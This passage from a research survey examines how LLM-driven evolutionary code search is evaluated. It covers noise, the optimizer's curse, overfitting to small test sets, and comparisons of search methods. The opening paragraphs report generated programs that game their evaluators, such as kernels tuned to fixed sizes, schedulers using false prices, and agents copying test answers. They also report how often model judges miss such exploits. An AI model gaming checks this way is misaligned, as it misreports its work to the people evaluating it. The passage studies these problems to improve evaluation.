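The paper concludes that more capable models produce more exploits. The evidence comes from two models on one task, always with the weaker model as the reader, so the trend needs wider testing. Oved and colleagues also saw a difference between models. When they used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-5 mini, none of the 118 winning transaction schedulers they checked left anything out, though three Cloudcast winners still used false prices.

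Readers of the code sometimes miss exploits and sometimes flag legitimate programs. Zhang and colleagues had two models examine the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after both corrections. The models agreed on six suspects, but only four were real exploits. The other two were ordinary kernels written for a fixed size. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested detection methods in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark in which agents can easily cheat on programming problems. They found that a model judge was highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests added little. Those clear cases include answers copied from the tests, which are easier to see in the code than a subtle numerical shortcut.

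Fetanat (2026) reports a much weaker result in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*. A 2024 model, Qwen-2.5-72B, judged answers to 421 programming problems without running them. Two-thirds of the answers from one damaged model were not valid Python, usually because of a stray bracket. The judge approved 61 per cent of those invalid answers. When there were 128 attempts per problem, the judge approved at least one answer for 96 per cent of the problems, but only 28 per cent had an answer that passed when run.

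The 28 per cent is probably too low, because some problems did not give the function name that their tests required. The missing names do not explain the approval of invalid code, since none of it could run. Newer judges should do better, but the experiment shows how repeated attempts hide a judge's errors, because a problem counts as solved after one mistaken approval. Python's syntax check would have caught every invalid answer with almost no computation.

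Even a small error rate matters in a search, because a single missed exploit could become the best program in the archive. Vaid's reviewer missed one of 172 exploits. At that rate, about six of every 1,000 would get through.

Judges are safer as a filter before a real test than as a replacement for it. Lange and colleagues used three judges to check new kernels for compilation, memory and numerical errors. The judges were right 82, 80 and 73 per cent of the time on small sets in which half the kernels were faulty. The harness generated eight kernels at a time and tested the four that looked best on a GPU. The GPU test could still reject a faulty kernel that a judge had approved, and wrongly rejecting a good kernel removed only one candidate from the search.

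## When a higher score is only luck

Even if an evaluator has no flaws that a program can exploit, its scores can be wrong because of noise or overfitting. Noise means that the same program gets a different score each time the evaluator runs it, for example because a language model starts training from different random numbers. Running the program again reveals this. Overfitting means that the search has kept a program that happens to suit the evaluator's limited set of test cases. The score is repeatable, so only testing the program on new cases reveals the problem.

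Neither error affects the 26-circle task, where the evaluator measures everything that people want and gives the same score every time. Luck still affects how good a program the model writes. For each of 36 programs that had set a new best score in their runs, Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The typical new program scored only 76 per cent as high as the original. The originals were partly due to luck, but that doesn't make their packings any worse.

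### A hundred useless edits

Suppose a loop tries 100 edits that have no real effect on a baseline program, such as renaming variables. The evaluator scores each of the 101 versions once. Each score is the same true value plus random noise with standard deviation s, and the loop keeps an edit whenever its score beats the best so far.

Among the first k scores, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the k-th score sets a new record with probability 1/k. The baseline is the first score. The average number of edits that the loop keeps is therefore

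```
1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/101 ≈ 4.2
```

About half of these new best scores come from the first ten edits, because 1/2 + ... + 1/11 ≈ 2.0. A chart of the best score therefore rises quickly and then flattens, as it would if the loop had found the easy improvements first.

The height of the best score follows from the bell curve. Let Φ(z) be the probability that one score is less than z standard deviations above the true value. All 101 scores are below that level with probability Φ(z)¹⁰¹, which equals one half at z ≈ 2.47. The average is slightly higher than this median:

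```
average best score = s · ∫ z · 101 · φ(z) · Φ(z)^100 dz ≈ 2.5 s above the true value
```

where φ is the bell curve itself. The loop therefore reports an average gain of about 2.5 s from edits that are worth nothing.

One fresh measurement of the winner removes this bias, because the luck in the old score doesn't carry over to the new one. The new score is still noisy, but on average it equals the true value. It will beat the old record only 1 time in 102, so the winner will nearly always seem to have become worse.

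Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest of many estimates is usually too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

The curse is weaker when the edits differ in value. Hu and Tang (2026) give a formula for this case in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Let h² be the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. If both the differences and the noise follow bell curves, a share h² of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real, and the rest is luck. When real differences are as large as the noise, h² is 1/2, so half of the lead disappears in a fresh measurement.

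Noise also makes a loop reject good edits. Suppose the noise has standard deviation s and the stored best score is 2.5s too high. An edit that truly improves the score by s will beat it only if the edit's own measurement is more than 1.5s too high, which happens 7 per cent of the time. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Measuring the current best again before each comparison would prevent it, but then half of all useless edits would pass, and so would nearly half of the slightly harmful ones. The program could get steadily worse even though every accepted edit appeared to be an improvement.

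### Noise in real searches

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.001 in validation bits per byte (val_bpb) for autoresearch on an H100 chip, measured from seven pairs of runs with different random seeds. The best of a hundred useless edits would therefore appear to improve the score by about 0.0025 by chance.

That is small compared with the gain from a good search. In the runs by Ferreira and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered val_bpb from about 0.991 to 0.977 in roughly 300 trials. The best of 300 useless edits would look about 2.9 s better than the baseline. If their H200 chip was as noisy as the H100, luck explains at most 0.003 of the 0.014 improvement.

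The number of kept edits also suggests that autoresearch finds real improvements. Useless edits alone would have produced about four record scores in the early run that kept 15 of 83 edits, and about six in the two-day run that kept 20 of 700. But we can't tell from these totals which kept edits were lucky. Karpathy noted after one session that a 5 per cent warm-up, a gradual start to the learning rate, "did NOT reproduce". Using 137 as the random seed, a change that should affect the score only by chance, hadn't helped either.

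Noise can be far worse on a small computer. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.038 across 26 five-minute runs of an autoresearch version for Apple chips on a Mac mini. With that much noise, the best of a hundred useless edits would appear to gain 0.095. A real change to the batch size gained 0.121, and a change to the network's depth gained 0.353. On this machine, one run is enough to detect a big improvement but not a small one. The slower chip may be noisier because it completes so few training steps in five minutes, though nobody tested whether longer runs would help.

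Requiring a minimum gain before accepting an edit doesn't solve the problem of lucky scores if the minimum is too low. The same paper cites a study that ran unchanged training code 693 times on a benchmark modelled on a training speed contest. With one run per change and a minimum gain of 64 training steps, about one useless change in seven would count as an improvement.

Systems that evolve instructions for AI agents have a harder problem, because an agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examines eight runs each of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, a method that evolves written advice for agents. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a set of problems that agents solve by typing commands. The searches tested each version once, and scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points. When the researchers tested every version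 eight times on the same tasks, the change in score was between −3.2 and +0.4 points. Because the tasks were the same, measurement noise must explain most of the difference.

In a separate test with 100 pieces of advice, comparing two pieces on one attempt per task picked the better one 49.7 per cent of the time, no more often than a coin toss. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models can write useful advice but that the searches can't identify it. Part of their evidence could itself be luck. In another pool of 100, the best piece led to success in 57.5 per cent of 160 attempts, against a pool average of 49.2 per cent. But if all 100 were equally good, each result would have a standard deviation of up to 4 points, so the best could lead by up to 10 points through luck alone. Their stronger evidence is that, when each task could use whichever piece suited it best, the real pool did about 3.3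 points better than a simulated pool of equally good pieces.

### Scores from a small set of cases

A program that can answer a share p of all possible questions will not score exactly p on a random sample of n. Its score has a standard deviation of

```
√(p · (1 − p) / n)
```

For p = 0.6, the sampling error is 12 points with 16 questions and 3 points with 256. The optimizer's curse also applies to this error, which takes the place of s. But rerunning a program on the same questions will reproduce its lucky score. The bias is usually smaller than for independent measurements, because versions of one program tend to get the same questions right.

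Hu and Tang tested the effect of n, the number of selection questions, in loops where a small language model rewrote its own instructions. They scored the resulting instructions on 600 held-out questions that the search had not used. In the main study, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than the held-out score with 16 selection questions, but only 1 to 5 points higher with 256.

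Their most striking results come from searches that started from good instructions, which left little room for real improvement. In TREC, the model classifies questions by the kind of answer they need, and in Banking77, it classifies messages from bank customers. The table shows average gains in percentage points.

| Search | Task | Selection questions | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
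| Greedy loop | TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Greedy loop | TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Greedy loop | Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Greedy loop | Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA | TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA | TREC | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The original GEPA paper used separate test sets, so these figures don't cast doubt on its published gains. Each row averages only four or five runs, and the experiments evolved instructions rather than programs, so the size of the gap could be quite different for code. But any search that picks the best of many candidates on a small sample is subject to the same bias.

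A larger selection set doesn't always lead to a better result. In the main study, it raised held-out gains on TREC by 6 to 10 points but made no clear difference on school mathematics problems. It didn't clearly help GEPA either, perhaps because each evaluation then uses more of the budget and leaves less for new candidates.

### Agent scaffolds on competition mathematics

An agent scaffold is a program that calls a language model several times and combines the replies into one answer. Gideoni and colleagues compared three ways of searching for scaffolds: ShinkaEvolve, the earlier system ADAS, and independent sampling. The scaffolds could call GPT-4.1-nano up to ten times per question. Each search scored its candidates on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, three times each. The researchers then tested the highest-scoring scaffolds on AIME 2025, which came out after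 the model's training data ended.

All three winners lost more than 10 percentage points between the two competitions. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain some of the loss. To estimate how much, the researchers tested a method that involved no search, in which they asked the model the same question five or ten times and took the most common answer. This majority vote lost only about 5 points, which suggests that at least 5 points of the searched scaffolds' loss came from how the searches selected them. On the 2025 questions, every searched scaffold did worse than the majority vote.

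Noise was part of the reason. When the researchers asked each question from 2024 ten times instead of three, the winning scaffolds' scores fell even on the questions that the searches had used. The apparent differences between the searches also shrank. On the new competition, a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat a run of the scaffold from independent sampling 49 per cent of the time.

### Private tests and hidden labels

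For program search, Pelleriti and colleagues tested overfitting on ten programming-contest problems from the Japanese site AtCoder. The searches had used the public test cases, and the researchers rescored the programs on the private cases that AtCoder uses for its final rankings. They report 30 combinations of search system and problem. Their text says that two of the four systems overfit on at least 30 per cent of their problems, but the counts in their table put three systems above that line:

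| System | Problems scored | Public and private scores rose | Public score rose, private score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Many of the nine losses are tiny. EvoX's three were 1, 3 and 45 points on AtCoder's rating scale, and the smallest could easily be chance. Only three losses exceeded 200 points, but those were severe. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's private result fell by 1,610 points while OpenEvolve's rose by 1,606. On another, OpenEvolve's fell by 1,995. A fall that large may mean the program failed completely on some private cases, rather than being slightly too well tuned to the public ones. The private score did not change for the other 12 combinations.

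MLE-bench, a collection of past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, allows a similar test. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), Toledo and colleagues estimated that submitting the program with the best test score, instead of the best validation score, would raise the share of competitions in which their agents win medals by roughly ten percentage points. This probably overstates what better selection could achieve, because the best test score is also partly luck.

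Later agents still choose programs by validation score. Gao and colleagues tested such a system on BioML-Bench, a set of 24 biomedical tasks, but kept the test labels outside the agents' workspace. The system's average result, better than 74.4 per cent of human entries, therefore can't come from fitting the test labels. The exception is six protein tasks, which the benchmark scores by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest). Hiding the labels keeps the final score unbiased, but it doesn't help the agents choose the right program to submit.

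### Measuring the finalists again

The simplest way to deal with noise is to run promising candidates again. The table shows how long this would take for the hundred useless edits at five minutes per run. The bias is how much the winner's score exceeds its true value on average.

| Procedure | Runs | Hours | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every version once | 101 | 8.4 | 2.5 s |
| Run every version four times and average | 404 | 33.7 | 1.25 s |
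| Run every version once, then the top five ten more times each | 151 | 12.6 | 0.37 s |
| Do the same, then run the winner another ten times | 161 | 13.4 | None |

The third procedure uses only the new runs to choose among the top five. A little bias remains because the winner is again the best of several noisy averages. The last ten runs are free of this bias because nobody uses them to choose anything.

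Oved and colleagues took a similar precaution with the transaction schedulers. They evaluated the best program from each run again before comparing the search methods, since a program can get the highest score because its random workload happened to be easy.

For scaffolds, Gideoni and colleagues recommend evaluating in stages, as AlphaEvolve can. The search tests every candidate on a few questions, then tests the top 20 per cent on many more. They estimate that this costs half as much as running the larger test on every candidate. In their experiment, the staged search found a scaffold that did better on the 2025 questions than any earlier winner, and about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

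Asking each AIME question ten times still leaves a standard deviation of more than one percentage point. Reducing it to half a point would take more than 60 repeats, at over 20 times the usual cost, and a single ordinary evaluation already costs between $1 and $10. For final results, the researchers recommend collecting at least 300 answers (ten repeats of a 30-question competition) and reporting a 95 per cent confidence interval.

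How many repeats are enough depends on the size of the gain. A standard formula, which Zeng and colleagues apply to agents, gives the number of runs needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

```
runs of each version ≥ 2 · (2.8 · s / Δ)²
```

Confirming a gain as large as the noise takes 16 runs of each version. On an H100, confirming an autoresearch gain of 0.001 would therefore take about 2.7 hours. A gain half that size would take 63 runs of each version, or 10.5 hours, which is longer than the search took in the example. Testing a group of kept edits together against the starting program, as Karpathy did at depth 24, usually makes more sense than testing each edit separately.

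Gao and colleagues use a rule that takes less compute during the search. Their system accepts an edit at once if the score rises by more than two standard deviations. If a smaller gain looks promising, the system repeats the run with a second seed. Some useless edits will still pass, because when two versions are equally good, a single run of the new one beats a single run of the old one by more than two standard deviations about 8 per cent of the time.

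### Comparing runs instead of averages

A few exceptional runs can dominate an average. Gideoni and colleagues give the example of one scaffold that always scores 20 per cent and another that scores 12 per cent nine times in ten and 100 per cent the rest of the time. The second has the higher average, 20.8 per cent, but scores lower in nine comparisons out of ten.

They recommend reporting the probability of improvement, P(A > B), the chance that one run of A beats one run of B, with ties counting as half. To choose among many scaffolds, they extend it to the probability that one run of A beats a run of every rival. Both measures still need several runs of each candidate, and neither accounts for the size of a win. Someone who will use a scaffold thousands of times and wants as many correct answers as possible should choose the one with the higher average.

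### Keeping a test set honest

More runs on the same questions can't correct for overfitting. That requires setting aside cases that the search never uses and scoring the final program on them once. If people change the program after seeing the result and then test it again, they are selecting on the test set too.

Cases held out for testing can't guide the search, and a small test set gives only a rough answer. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a search with 16 selection questions. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But 5.7 points is as large as many real gains, and they estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

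Stricter rules for accepting a candidate need no extra data, but Hu and Tang tested several over complete searches and none beat the greedy rule overall. One rule chose the best candidate on half of the selection questions and required it to win on the other half too, which leaves only eight questions for each decision when there are 16. Another required a statistically significant gain, which rejected so many good edits on TREC that the final programs were 7 and 12 points worse than the greedy loop's.

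If people must use a test set repeatedly, they can limit what each test reveals. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a rule for this in 2015, called the Ladder, for the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions:

```
if score > best + step:
    best = score, rounded to the nearest step
show best
```

A competitor whose program doesn't beat the old best score by the required step sees only that old score, and can't tell whether the program was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse. This makes it hard to fit a program to the test cases through many small adjustments. With a step of one percentage point, the displayed accuracy can rise at most 100 times, however many programs people submit. A search harness could apply the same rule to a second set of cases and show the model only the resulting score.

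The Ladder hides any gain smaller than its step, whether the gain is real or lucky. The step has to be large enough to cover the sampling error, which is about 3 points with 256 test questions and an accuracy near 60 per cent. If a search improves a program by one point at a time, the reported score might therefore not change for several improvements in a row.

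## Whether the search method deserves the credit

A record can survive a stricter evaluator and a fresh measurement and still be weak evidence for the search method behind it. Papers on evolutionary systems usually present a new method together with the records it set, which invites this argument:

1. The system found a better program than anyone had before.
2. The system searches by method M.
3. Therefore M is a good way to search.

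The conclusion doesn't follow, because the system also has a language model, a prompt, a budget and some number of runs, and any of these could explain the record. The contribution of M is a difference between two scores:

```
contribution of M = score(M, model, prompt, budget, runs)
                    − score(simpler method, same model, prompt, budget, runs)
```

A record supplies only the first of these scores.

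Changing the model can matter more than changing the method. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) compared systems that prove theorems, including their own simple loop, h1. With Claude Opus 4.7, h1 proved 9 of 23 graduate-level theorems, and MerLean, which uses a hand-designed workflow, proved 10. With the next model, Opus 4.8, h1 proved 13. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 older models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, and their final results differed widely. How well each model did without the loop explained only part of the difference, so some models seem to be better than others at improving existing work.

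Giving every method the same hints may not make a comparison fair, because a hint can help one method and hurt another. ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt for the 26-circle task probably helped ShinkaEvolve, but when Gideoni and colleagues gave it to two simple methods, both did worse, with their sums of radii falling from 2.632 to 2.626 and from 2.636 to 2.621. The researchers suspect that the prompt corrects mistakes that ShinkaEvolve in particular tends to make.

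The number of runs also matters on this task. In tests by Oved and colleagues, an average run of EvoX reached 2.614, below the best sum known before AlphaEvolve (2.634), while the best of 40 runs reached 2.636. A team that reports only its best run could therefore claim a record even if most runs of its method fall short of the previous best.

Some studies that control for these things compare a search with independent sampling to test whether feedback from earlier programs helps at all. Others compare a population-based search with a greedy loop to test whether archives, islands and similar mechanisms add anything to that feedback.

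### Twenty dollars per problem

Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods budgets of $20 each for nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's white paper. All three used Gemini 2.5 models and prompts with little domain knowledge. One simple method was independent sampling. The other, called sequential sampling here, repeatedly shows the model earlier programs picked at random.

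| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
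| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Largest to smallest distance, 16 points | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

All three methods found the same answer on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling won four and lost three. Sequential sampling therefore looks about as good as ShinkaEvolve here, and independent sampling somewhat worse. Both sampling methods needed one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

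Each ShinkaEvolve figure comes from a single run, because testing all three methods cost more than $70 per problem. Its result on the circle task may have been lucky, since it reached 2.63598 in only one of three runs when Gideoni and colleagues tested a minimal prompt. Its results on other problems may equally have been unlucky. However, the comparison doesn't seem biased against ShinkaEvolve. One of the researchers works at Sakana AI, which developed it, and ShinkaEvolve's lead author helped with the runs. The team also adjusted some of its settings because the defaults did worse.

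The simple methods also did well outside mathematics. The team compared them with AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for Kaggle competitions, on ten such competitions from MLE-bench, allowing 24 hours on one GPU for each. Sequential sampling did better than AIDE on six of the ten, and independent sampling did better on two. Programs for these tasks almost never ran on the first try, so the team let both simple methods debug them. Even independent sampling therefore needed some feedback.

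On ten optimization problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, each method could generate 50 programs per problem. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. The 50-program limit may disadvantage ShinkaEvolve, because it often edits part of a program instead of rewriting all of it, and on the mathematical problems this slowed its early progress.

### What a proposal costs

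Fifty proposals from one method can cost far more than fifty from another. In October 2026, Oved and colleagues measured the cost in the 600 runs they also audited for exploits. The runs covered three evolutionary methods and five tasks, and all used GPT-5 mini. For comparison, they drew 8,000 independent samples for each task.

A proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the method and the task, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. The prompt for a proposal includes earlier programs, which grow longer during a run. Evolutionary methods also make extra model calls, for example to retry a failed edit.

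On the Heilbronn task, an AdaEvolve proposal costs 34,121 tokens, an OpenEvolve proposal 17,990 and an independent sample about 4,100. The tokens for one AdaEvolve run would therefore buy:

```
AdaEvolve:   200 proposals × 34,121   = 6.82 million tokens
OpenEvolve:  6.82 million / 17,990    ≈ 379 proposals
Sampling:    6.82 million / 4,100     ≈ 1,660 programs
```

If each method got 200 proposals, AdaEvolve would use 1.9 times as many tokens as OpenEvolve and more than eight times as many as independent sampling. Giving each method the same number of model calls instead would remove little of this difference, because later calls have longer prompts.

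The table shows by how much the three evolutionary methods outperformed independent sampling. Oved and colleagues repeated the two mathematical tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Task | GPT-5 mini, equal proposals | GPT-5 mini, equal tokens | Second model, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% (Haiku) |
| Circle packing | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% (Haiku) |
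| Cloudcast | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% | 53 to 59% (Gemini) |
| Transaction scheduling | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% | 15 to 25% (Gemini) |
| PRISM | 0% | 0% | 6 to 15% (Gemini) |

These figures exclude the transaction-scheduling exploit and the other invalid programs that the audit found. With GPT-5 mini and equal tokens, evolution led by 5 per cent or less on 11 of the 15 combinations of method and task, was slightly behind on one, and led by 23 to 28 per cent on the three Heilbronn combinations.

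Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artifact of how the search budget is measured. But measuring it in tokens instead of proposals reduced evolution's lead only from 9 to 7 per cent on average, even though independent sampling got about six times as many attempts. The extra attempts helped little because independent sampling had almost stopped improving.

### Where feedback pays

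That levelling-off also favours evolution. The last doubling of the sample count raised the best score by 0.00 per cent on circle packing, by less than half a per cent on PRISM and transaction scheduling, and by 1.4 per cent on Heilbronn. The evolutionary methods were still improving at that point, and the comparison used only about a fifth of their logged proposals, so their lead would probably grow with a larger budget. Cloudcast may be an exception, because the last doubling there still added 3.6 per cent and a few more doublings could close the 5 per cent gap.

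A small percentage difference can also be important. On circle packing, EvoX beat 8,000 independent samples by 4 per cent. Its score never exceeded 2.636, so the best of those samples must have scored about 2.53. That gap is large for this task, because the whole improvement from the old record of 2.634 to today's best is less than 0.1 per cent. Setting a record with GPT-5 mini therefore required feedback.

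How much credit the search method deserves depends on the model. Gideoni and colleagues reached 2.632 on the circle task with only 2,000 independent samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, though their prompt also differed. Evolution's average lead on the three systems tasks was 30 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2 per cent with GPT-5 mini. Oved and colleagues accept that their results don't settle how much search is worth.

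Feedback should help most on tasks where a program can be improved many times in a row. Oved and colleagues explain the Heilbronn results this way, since editing a good program there keeps producing better ones. The 11-dimensional kissing number looks like another such task, because AlphaEvolve found far more spheres than either simple method. But ShinkaEvolve, which is also evolutionary, found fewer than both simple methods for the same $20, so an evolutionary method alone doesn't explain AlphaEvolve's result. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, and its developers had learned how to set up this problem. AlphaEvolve's own ablations are better evidence that evolution helped, because removing it made the results on this problem worse.

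### Many short runs or a few long ones

A budget of proposals can go into more runs or longer ones. With k runs of t proposals each, the budget is k · t. The result is the best program from any run. Researchers usually report one to three runs of a fixed length.

In a September 2026 paper, Oved and colleagues used logged runs of the same three methods to calculate the expected best score for every combination of number of runs and proposals per run, up to 40 runs of 200 proposals. With a total of about 800 proposals on PRISM, the best split was 4 runs of 196 for EvoX and 36 runs of 22 for OpenEvolve. Comparing methods at any single split can therefore favor one over another.

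The number of runs can even change which method comes first:

| Task | Runs | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (thousandths) | 1 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Cloudcast (thousandths) | 40 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 1.59 |
| Heilbronn (hundredths) | 1 | 2.955 | 2.931 | 3.039 |
| Heilbronn (hundredths) | 40 | 3.523 | 3.388 | 3.498 |
| Circle packing | 1 | 2.6141 | 2.5472 | 2.6137 |
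| Circle packing | 40 | 2.6360 | 2.6234 | 2.6358 |

The paper's most striking example is Cloudcast, where EvoX goes from last to first, but this change may depend on an exploit. EvoX's best Cloudcast program was one of those with false prices, and without that program EvoX and AdaEvolve had the same lead over independent sampling. The change of order on Heilbronn doesn't have this problem, because the audit found no exploits there.

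The figures for 40 runs are also less reliable than those for one run. Each one-run figure is an average over 40 runs, but each 40-run figure is the score of the single best program found. On Heilbronn, EvoX's best program beat AdaEvolve's by less than 1 per cent, so another 40 runs of each could easily reverse the order. The data show that one run is too few to rank these methods, but not which method is best with many runs.

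### Populations against greedy loops

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a population improves a greedy loop. Their baseline was a greedy loop that generates 4, 8 or 16 new versions at each step. They added the parts of OpenEvolve and of TTT-Discover's search (without its training) to this baseline one at a time. They tested the resulting 30 harnesses on 12 combinations of four open models and three mathematical tasks, using 3.1 million model calls.

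The researchers ran each harness five times per combination, with the same number of calls as the baseline. They compared the best of those five runs with the best of five drawn at random from a pool of 30 or 100 baseline runs. They repeated the draw 100,000 times and counted how often the harness won on at least 7 of the 12 combinations.

The top harness differed from the baseline only in picking a parent at random from the whole history for one step in five. It won in 91 per cent of the draws, with a p-value of 0.023, meaning that a harness no better than the baseline would do this well about 2 per cent of the time. But if all 30 harnesses were no better than the baseline, on average one or two would still have a p-value below 0.05. After a correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.68. The complete OpenEvolve design won in only 3 per cent of the draws.

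The test could easily have missed a modest real gain, since it had five runs per harness and a strict correction. It also covered relatively small models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and runs of 160 to 1,600 calls. AlphaEvolve uses larger models and thousands of proposals, which might give a population more time to help. But giving each harness the same number of tokens, instead of the same number of calls, would probably have made OpenEvolve look worse, because its prompts include extra programs from the archive.

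Gupta and colleagues suggest treating the harness as a setting to tune for each problem. A run's score at the halfway point was a good guide to its final rank, so weak runs can stop early. Their best schedule starts 12 runs with different harnesses, then cuts them to 5, 2 and 1 after each quarter:

```
12 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 5 full runs
```

In simulations based on the recorded runs, this schedule averaged 85.75 per cent on their scale, compared with 84.35 per cent for five full runs of the baseline, which is a small gain for a more complicated procedure.

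*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) argues for keeping the greedy loop. Each round, its method generates 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far and replaces that program if the best edit scores at least as high. It has no archive and never trains the model. On the 26-circle task, it reached 2.6359830849 with gpt-oss-20b after 14 rounds, or 7,168 model calls, in under five hours on eight H100 GPUs. On Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, it reached 0.380898, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. On sums and differences of sets, it scored about 4 per cent below AlphaEvolve.

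The researchers point out that the simple methods of Gideoni and colleagues didn't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and that Gupta and colleagues never matched AlphaEvolve's scores. The complaint is reasonable, because a component that makes no difference to mediocre results could still matter near a record. But records alone can't show that either hill sampling or AlphaEvolve is the better method, because the models and budgets differed. On the circle task, hill sampling leads ThetaEvolve by less than a hundred-millionth, and Beck and colleagues warn that at this precision rounding can decide whether a packing is valid.

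Their controlled tests are more informative. On the circle and minimum-overlap tasks, hill sampling did better than repeatedly editing the starting program, so feedback helped. On the third task there was no clear difference. The researchers then tried adding other components to hill sampling, such as separate populations, a choice among several top programs, and extra programs picked for their diversity. None gave a significant improvement, but they were tested with only one model and only on the minimum-overlap problem. The researchers chose that problem because it needs the fewest rounds, which also means separate populations have little time to help.

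### An evolutionary system and its simple version

Developers of evolutionary systems have also tested simple alternatives. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs for the proof checker Lean. Several of the researchers also worked on AlphaEvolve.

Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so an unfinished proof has no natural score. The full agent therefore has a cheaper model compare unfinished proofs and turns the results into chess-style ratings. It keeps the proofs in a shared archive and uses the ratings to choose which to extend. It can also call AlphaProof to fill in missing steps. The basic agent only revises one proof in response to Lean's error messages, and separate attempts share nothing.

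The full agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The basic agent, using the same main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems but about twice as expensive on the others. Versions of the basic agent with smaller models solved none, so the model was essential.

The comparison favors the full agent in one respect, because the researchers tested the basic agent only on problems that the full agent had already solved. They would have missed any of the other 344 problems that the basic agent could solve.

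Tsoukalas and colleagues call the basic agent's success surprising. When they planned the work, simple loops did poorly on competition problems, so they chose the full agent. They attribute the change since then to better models and to Lean's feedback. They still see an advantage for the full agent on the hardest problems, but say this advantage "may diminish" as models improve.

Moalla and colleagues tested this with h1 and the same Gemini model. On five of the Erdős problems, h1 succeeded in 82.5 per cent of its single long attempts, at an average cost of $121 per success. The full agent succeeded 76 per cent of the time, at $317 per success. These five exclude problem 125, one of the two on which the full agent had been much cheaper. All 16 of h1's attempts at that problem failed because Lean ran out of time. Counting it as a failure would lower h1's average to 69 per cent. The figures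 for the full agent come from the earlier paper, not from a new run.

Long attempts were also cheaper than repeated ones at a success rate of 82.5 per cent. Reaching that rate cost $138 with one attempt and $202 with three, including the cost of failures. With larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates, so whether to run longer attempts or more of them depends on the budget here too.

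Two simple loops can perform very differently. AxProverBase writes a complete new proof after each round of feedback, while h1 makes small edits and checks the file after each one. With the same model and $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 competition problems and h1 solved 69. Part of a system's success can therefore come from its harness even if its rule for choosing parents adds nothing, because the harness determines how quickly and cheaply the model gets useful feedback.

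## Whether the results are new and hold up in use

Whichever part of a system deserves the credit, a headline about its result can contain four separate claims:

- The result is valid, meaning that the program or construction does what its description promises.
- It beats the best published result.
- It is new knowledge. Experts did not already have the idea, and could not have got the same result from a standard tool.
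- It is useful outside the test that selected it.

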